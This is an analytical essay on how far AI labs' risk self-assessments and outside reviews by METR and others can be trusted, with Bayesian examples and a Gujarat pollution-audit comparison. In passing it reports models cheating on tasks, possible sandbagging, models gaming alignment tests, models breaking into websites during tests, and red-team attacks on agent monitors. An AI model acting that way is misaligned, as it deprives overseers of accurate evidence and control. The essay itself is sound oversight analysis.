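Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. They voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much the best internal model sped up their work. Brinsa reports that the October average was about 12 times, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

The speed of research depends only partly on how fast the researcher works. Suppose a project takes six days of coding and analysis and six days of waiting for a training run. If AI makes the researcher 12 times faster, the coding and analysis take half a day, but the training run still takes six days. The project now takes 6.5 days instead of 12, which is about 1.8 times as fast. The extra experiments that AI makes possible may also be worth less than the earlier ones. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that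 they now try far more. They presumably skipped the least promising ideas first.

Cotra shows with a simple model how a large personal speed-up could produce a doubling. Suppose half of a lab's normal progress comes from better methods and half from larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

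*speed of improvement = √(labour × experiment computing)*

With the same computing power, improving methods three times as fast therefore takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the initial speed-up at 4 to 9 times. She raises her estimate to about 10 because faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and have to work harder for the next ones.

This is close to the 12 in the polls, but it doesn't confirm them. If labour mattered more than computing power, a smaller speed-up would be enough, and if it mattered less, even 12 might be too little. Under the model, staff who vote for 12 and evaluators who estimate 2 could both be right, because they are measuring different things. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, argued separately that code output, a third quantity, can rise by a different amount from researchers' productivity.

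Outside researchers had doubted earlier figures of this kind. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a median speed-up of 2 times among its heaviest users. In a thread that the LessWrong user wunan quoted, METR's Hjalmar Wijk said he suspected the figure was inflated. After a later survey found a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. It also suggested that Anthropic leave such surveys out if the company did not consider them meaningful.

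In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR expected this difference because people who can do something quickly often do more of it than is worthwhile. It also gave tentative reasons to think that even the value estimates were too high.

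### The developer trial

METR had its own reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20 percent, but it had actually increased their time by 19 percent. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) covers this result.

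The trial shows that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them even when they have no obvious financial stake in the answer. METR cited it when criticising Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. The trial is a reason to distrust the survey, but it doesn't suggest that the survey understated the danger, because the programmers had overestimated AI. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have been too ready to say that Opus 4.6 could replace a colleague, and the true risk would have been even lower than their answers implied. METR was more worried that staff could not judge how much a model they had used only briefly might achieve with better supporting software.

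The trial is also out of date as a measure of what AI tools can do. When METR tried to repeat it, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any tasks without AI. These were probably the people whom AI helped most, so leaving them out would make the estimate of AI's benefit too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably measure the time of people who ran several AI agents at once. METR (2026) wrote in February that developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier, but that its new data were very weak evidence of how much faster.

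### Agreement and self-disclosed mistakes

METR has more often agreed with Anthropic's ratings than disputed them. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR read an unredacted draft and agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (March 2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 and thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. This record makes it harder to argue that METR objects to whatever a lab writes.

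These reviews differed in how much they could find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the part of the August report about models that might act against their developers' intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers with only the report can test whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but they can't discover evidence that the company left out. METR found the problem with the 1.97 figure because it could compare a public statement with a private one.

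Anthropic also reported failures of its own that outsiders might never have found. In August it disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen what people ask a model and what it answers. This classifier is meant to stop a model from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and nobody had noticed the gap for eleven months (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic then raised its rating of that danger from "very low" in February to "low".

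Anthropic also admitted several mistakes in training. It had repeatedly let its models' written reasoning influence their scores. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which may make the reasoning less useful to people checking what the model is doing. Anthropic had also trained a model directly on examples of bad behaviour during a production run. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as serious as these, but had not expected Anthropic to publish them.

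Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had become less certain. Mowshowitz thought the rating should be at least "low" and leaned towards "medium". He also asked how confident Anthropic could be of noticing a serious problem, since its models had broken into real websites during tests and it had found out only in a later review, after similar events at OpenAI.

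### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other frontier labs offer less to compare. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR tested whether the model could pose a catastrophic risk of loss of control. A model that deliberately did badly on the tests would look safer than it was, so METR used another AI system to search GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this. METR concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, though it found many cases of the model cheating on tasks. OpenAI also answered a checklist about how it had built and tested the model, and METR wrote that the answers made it more confident in its results. This is some evidence in OpenAI's favour, but METR was partly relying on what the company told it.

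From February to March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start operating without their developers' permission. A shared assessment is a better basis for comparing developers than their own reports, which may cover different dangers and use the same words for different levels of risk.

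Comparing labs by their known mistakes would be unfair to those that disclose the most. Suppose two labs each make ten mistakes in their self-assessments. One publishes a long report, invites reviewers and admits its errors, so the public learns of eight. The other publishes only a summary, so the public learns of two, and the first lab looks four times as careless. Most of the mistakes described here are Anthropic's, perhaps largely because it published enough for people to find them.

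Benchmark results from other developers also complicate the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, improvement since October 2025 was only 1.4 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the difference. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, so that part of the later rise only made up for that error. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make its scores a better guide to real progress.

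### Whether the errors follow the incentive

Anthropic's known errors mostly made its models look less risky than they were. It counted a missing answer as a no, and it asked only employees who had given a worrying answer to reconsider. It rated the danger from weapons too low while a safeguard had a gap, and it told the public that its research had sped up less than twofold when it privately thought a higher figure plausible. One would expect errors in this direction from a company that prefers not to reach its thresholds, although a company selling shares may also gain from telling investors that its research is speeding up.

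Some of these errors were almost bound to be optimistic, because when a company discovers that a safeguard has failed, its earlier rating will always look too high. The gap in the classifier is evidence that Anthropic checked its safeguards too little, but the fact that the error was optimistic is not evidence about the company's motive.

In a fast-moving field, even an honest analyst can underestimate the current pace of progress. Suppose a lab's models gain one point a month for 18 months and then two points a month for six. An analyst who estimates the current pace from the full two years will report the average, 1.25 points a month, when the current pace is 2. In February Anthropic wrote, with low confidence, that progress had been relatively steady over the past year. METR later dated the acceleration to around October 2025, but it could do so partly because it had scores from models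 that did not exist in February.

People without a stake in Anthropic made the same mistake, and some made a larger one. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's assessment. The insiders' estimate was closer to METR's figure than Greenblatt's was, probably because they had access to models he couldn't see.

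Labs and outside reviewers alike lacked adequate tools for measuring progress. METR estimates a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were still warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

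An estimate of acceleration that turns out too low is weak evidence that a company shaded it to avoid a threshold. Shaded estimates might be too low 90 percent of the time. In a field with a steady pace, honest estimates would be too low about half the time, so a low estimate would be 1.8 times as likely from a company that shades as from an honest one. But if the pace is rising and honest estimates are too low 85 percent of the time, it would be less than 1.1 times as likely.

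The choices Anthropic made about evidence it already had are more informative, because weak measurement doesn't explain them. Without a better benchmark, Anthropic could have offered staff an answer below 50 percent, followed up with all 16 of them, and written "about 2" in August. Each choice not to do so made the result look more reassuring. These choices still don't prove that Anthropic wanted to avoid the threshold, because people who sincerely believe a model is far from dangerous will also look harder at answers that suggest otherwise.

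## How much weight a self-assessment deserves

A reader can decide how much to believe a lab's next report without knowing why its earlier errors tended to understate risk. The reader only needs to estimate how often the lab would report "low risk" if its model were safe, and how often it would do so if the model were dangerous. They can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the report should change their belief.

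Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being seriously dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. Its developer would report "low risk" with probability 0.98 if the model is safe and 0.70 if it is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 divided by 0.98, or about 0.71, so the report lowers the chance of danger from 10 percent to only about 7 percent. An outside evaluator might report "low risk" with probability 0.95 for a safe model and 0.20 for a dangerous one. The ratio is then about 0.21, and the report lowers the chance to about 2 percent. Nobody has measured these rates for a real lab or evaluator, and a careful lab could easily do better than a careless evaluator.

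The developer could have a rate of 0.70 without lying. Its tests may miss most dangers, its staff may explain away bad results, or its managers may hold back the worst ones. The rate covers all of these causes, so a reader can use it without deciding which applies.

A good track record does little to show which kind of assessor the reader is dealing with. If 10 of 100 such models were dangerous, a lab that reported "low risk" every time, without looking, would judge 90 correctly. The developer in the example would judge 91 correctly, and the evaluator 93 or 94. Their records look similar because most of the models are safe, but the three would pass 10, 7 and 2 of the dangerous models, respectively.

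A report can reach a true conclusion and still be poor evidence for it. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report on automated research that the risk was very low, but found the published evidence "inadequate to establish this".

### Admissions against interest

On the same numbers, the developer's bad news is much more informative than its good news. The developer would report a serious danger with probability 0.02 if the model is safe and 0.30 if it is dangerous. Its warning is therefore 15 times as likely if the model is dangerous, and raises the chance of danger from 10 percent to more than 60 percent. For the evaluator, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.80, a ratio of 16, and a warning raises the chance to 64 percent. So the two warnings deserve almost equal weight, although the developer's reassurance deserves far less than the evaluator's. Someone who discounted everything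 the developer published by the same amount would undervalue its warnings, which are its most useful statements.

How much weight a warning deserves depends on how rarely a developer with a safe model would issue one. If frightening announcements attract customers, such a developer might issue one with probability 0.15 instead of 0.02. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, and the warning raises the chance of danger to about 18 percent.

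Anthropic's disclosures differ from one another in this respect. A statement that a model is extraordinarily good at breaking into computers may help to sell it. An admission that a model's safeguard against biological weapons had a gap doesn't attract buyers, so it is much closer to the case with a ratio of 15. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for accelerated research falls in between, since it brings expensive duties but may also please investors.

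Companies seldom have a reason to exaggerate an embarrassing fault, but they may have reasons to play it down. So when a company admits to one, a reader can usually assume the fault is at least as serious as the company says.

### Questions to ask about a report

The developer's reassurance was weak because they would have said the same about a dangerous model 70 percent of the time. Readers can judge how weak a real report is by looking for ways a dangerous model could have passed.

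A self-assessment deserves less weight if the developer moves the threshold after seeing the result. Suppose a test puts 80 percent of dangerous models above a threshold set in advance, but the company finds reasons to set aside half of those results. It will then report "low risk" for 60 percent of dangerous models, including 40 percent that the test caught. Anthropic may have been right to rely on its staff survey when Claude Opus 4.6 scored just above the company's threshold for one set of research tests, but a threshold adds to a reader's confidence only if crossing it has consequences.

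A test may also be unable to give a clearly bad result. Anthropic's staff survey had this fault, because its lowest answer covered everything below 50 percent. Attempts to defeat a safeguard are better tests, because the people making them want to succeed. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes two such attempts from 2026. In the first, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the second, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. If the attackers had found none, the companies could have cited that as real evidence in their favour.

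The choice of assessor matters even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a developer privately consults five evaluators like the one in the example, whose errors are independent, and publishes only a favourable report. A dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing each evaluator, so its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least one. The published report lowers the chance of danger only from 10 percent to about 7 percent, so it is no better evidence than the developer's own word.

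A right to veto publication removes the warnings. If there is only one evaluator, a published favourable report is still as informative as before, because a dangerous model had only a 20 percent chance of getting one. Only people who know that a review took place can treat a missing report as a bad sign. An evaluator who expects a veto may also soften a finding to get it published, which makes favourable reports weaker evidence too.

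When a developer redacts passages, the reader still gets the conclusion but can't check whether the evidence supports it. It helps a great deal if the evaluator is allowed to say that something is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The condition with the best evidence is payment, and that evidence comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required certain polluting plants to submit yearly audits by private firms, which the plants chose and paid. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different system and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

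The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants, and in the second year an auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is mostly soot and dust. The economists' own measurements put the figure at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

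These figures allow a rough estimate of how informative an audit was. If every plant the auditors reported as over the limit really was over it, then out of every 100 plants they correctly passed 41 and wrongly passed 52. A plant that passed its audit still had a 56 percent chance of being over the limit, only slightly less than the 59 percent chance for a plant picked at random.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. If the same reduction applied evenly here, the auditors would wrongly pass about 10 plants instead of 52, and a plant with a clean audit would have about a 20 percent chance of breaking the rule. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest auditors. The plants also responded by polluting less.

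Since the economists introduced several changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. AI is also harder to audit than a chimney, because a second technician can measure the chimney's smoke again a few weeks later, but nobody can measure now whether a future model will escape control. Second evaluators could still repeat many of the measurements that labs now report, such as benchmark scores or the share of harmful requests that a safeguard blocks.

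### Access, payment and redaction at the labs

The terms for outside reviews of AI companies changed several times in 2026. In a pilot with four companies that spring, METR first wrote a private report for each one. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could include in the public version. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

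Anthropic gave up the veto for METR in October. Under the terms it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR staff have access similar to an employee's and publish their own results. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information that it defined in advance, but it also decides what falls into them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights.

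METR's assessment of 5 November, most of which it carried out before that announcement, shows how much a company can withhold without a veto. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

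METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and model evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It can afford to refuse payment because it has other funding. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company, is closer to the old system in Gujarat, because Anthropic chose its evaluator and pays it. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will work inside Anthropic to test its models and their safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work. It acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see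 or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

A month later, Anthropic listed independence as a requirement for evaluators, explaining that they should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is very large and might not depend on any one client. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it probably gains if customers believe that models like Claude are safe.

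OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November 2026 with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delay matters more in AI than in most industries. METR's verdict on Anthropic's models as of 15 July came almost four months later, when Anthropic already had newer ones.

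All these arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois has passed the first US state law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). A legal duty prevents a company from ending its audits when it dislikes the results, but it doesn't make the audits truthful, as Gujarat's legally required plant audits showed. Who appoints and pays the auditors in Illinois, and whether anyone repeats their tests, may matter as much as the duty itself.

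None of the labs' arrangements has all the features of the reformed system in Gujarat. METR takes no fee, but Anthropic and OpenAI invited it rather than having it assigned to them at random. No second team routinely repeats its work, and redactions would make that hard for outsiders. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

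### What outsiders know

An evaluator with no stake in the answer is of little use if they don't know enough to find it. If they couldn't tell safe models from dangerous ones and reported "low risk" 80 percent of the time in either case, that report would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The biased developer's report, with a ratio of 0.71, would be better evidence. Labs know things that outsiders don't, as Anthropic's fairly good estimate of its own acceleration showed.

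Access can close part of this gap, and METR got more access than it had expected for its November assessment. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, so its estimates for those models rest on records Anthropic supplied.

Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, told a technology conference in October that evaluators also need expertise suited to the system they assess. According to EconoTimes, she said that evaluators who use different methods get results that are hard to compare, and that someone who wants to repeat a test may need the model's weights. An evaluator may also misjudge a model by testing it without the software that turns it into an agent, since better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The same two questions therefore apply to an evaluator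 as to a developer: how often would it pass a safe model, and how often would it pass a dangerous one?

### Dependence on access

Evaluators need the labs' cooperation, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the labs. METR lists 15 reports on models' autonomous abilities, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights are public, so METR could run the models without permission. It could not have run an unreleased model from Anthropic or OpenAI that way.

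Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. He notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have a conflict of interest.

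His argument about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic can ask METR's six people to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners. His argument about ties gives a reason to expect leniency, but METR's record so far is some evidence against that. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, METR publicly questioned the company's claim that it had not yet reached its threshold. That record comes from a time when METR still thought the risk of catastrophe was low. A finding that a company must withdraw a profitable model would be a much harder test of the relationship.

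METR's staff also share much of the labs' paradigm, and assessors who use the same methods can make the same mistakes. In the example, if the developer and the evaluator err independently and both report "low risk", the chance of danger falls below 2 percent. If the evaluator relies on the developer's tests and misses danger whenever the developer does, its agreement adds no information and the chance stays near 7 percent.

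This could easily happen with tests of whether a model has bad intentions. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a model does well on such tests because it is safe or because training taught it to game them. A second evaluator who ran the same tests would be fooled too. Cotra, who was giving her own views and not METR's, wants scientists from outside the industry to examine the evidence as well. They would bring a fresh perspective, and would suffer from a loss of control over AI without gaining as much as lab employees from faster AI development.

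Cotra also thinks verification is premature, because the labs' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants evaluators to work more like scientists by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers could then judge the evaluators as well, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. METR's own work does not fully meet this standard. When it investigated an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

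### When disclosure helps competitors

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for two reasons: the removed material had commercial value, and rivals could have used it to speed up their own research. The second reason should matter to anyone who fears a race to build more powerful AI, since a method that doubled the speed of research at one lab could do the same at others. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't judge which purpose they served without seeing the removed passages.

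An evaluator who has seen both versions can partly make up for this. METR (2026) received the unredacted text when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. METR has also suggested that companies could show sensitive information to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries without publishing it, according to a summary in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. After the November assessment, Mowshowitz went further and endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see what it knows.

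Some information should reach competitors. Labs rarely share details privately, for social and legal reasons, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from publications. Cotra has talked to researchers at AI companies who read rivals' risk reports for help with practical problems such as monitoring, but those researchers found too little detail to use. A description of how a safeguard failed could help other labs avoid the same failure without making anyone's models more capable.

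### The cost of distrust

If readers hold every admission against the company that made it, companies will admit less. In the proposal that PulseAugur summarises, METR acknowledged that disclosure requirements might even encourage developers to avoid discovering risks.

Readers can reduce this problem by treating a missing report as evidence of danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 percent of labs with safe models would publish a detailed risk report, but only 50 percent of labs with dangerous ones would. If a reader initially puts the chance of danger at 10 percent, a missing report should raise it to about 36 percent. A reader who ignores the missing report will underestimate the danger. However, a small company might publish nothing only because it has no staff to write a report. A law that made every large developer publish the same things would remove the advantage of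 keeping quiet.

One lab's admission is often evidence about other labs too. When Anthropic disclosed the gap in its classifier, readers had reason to think worse of its safeguards, and some reason to think worse of similar safeguards at companies that had reported no gaps, especially if those companies had not described how they looked for gaps.
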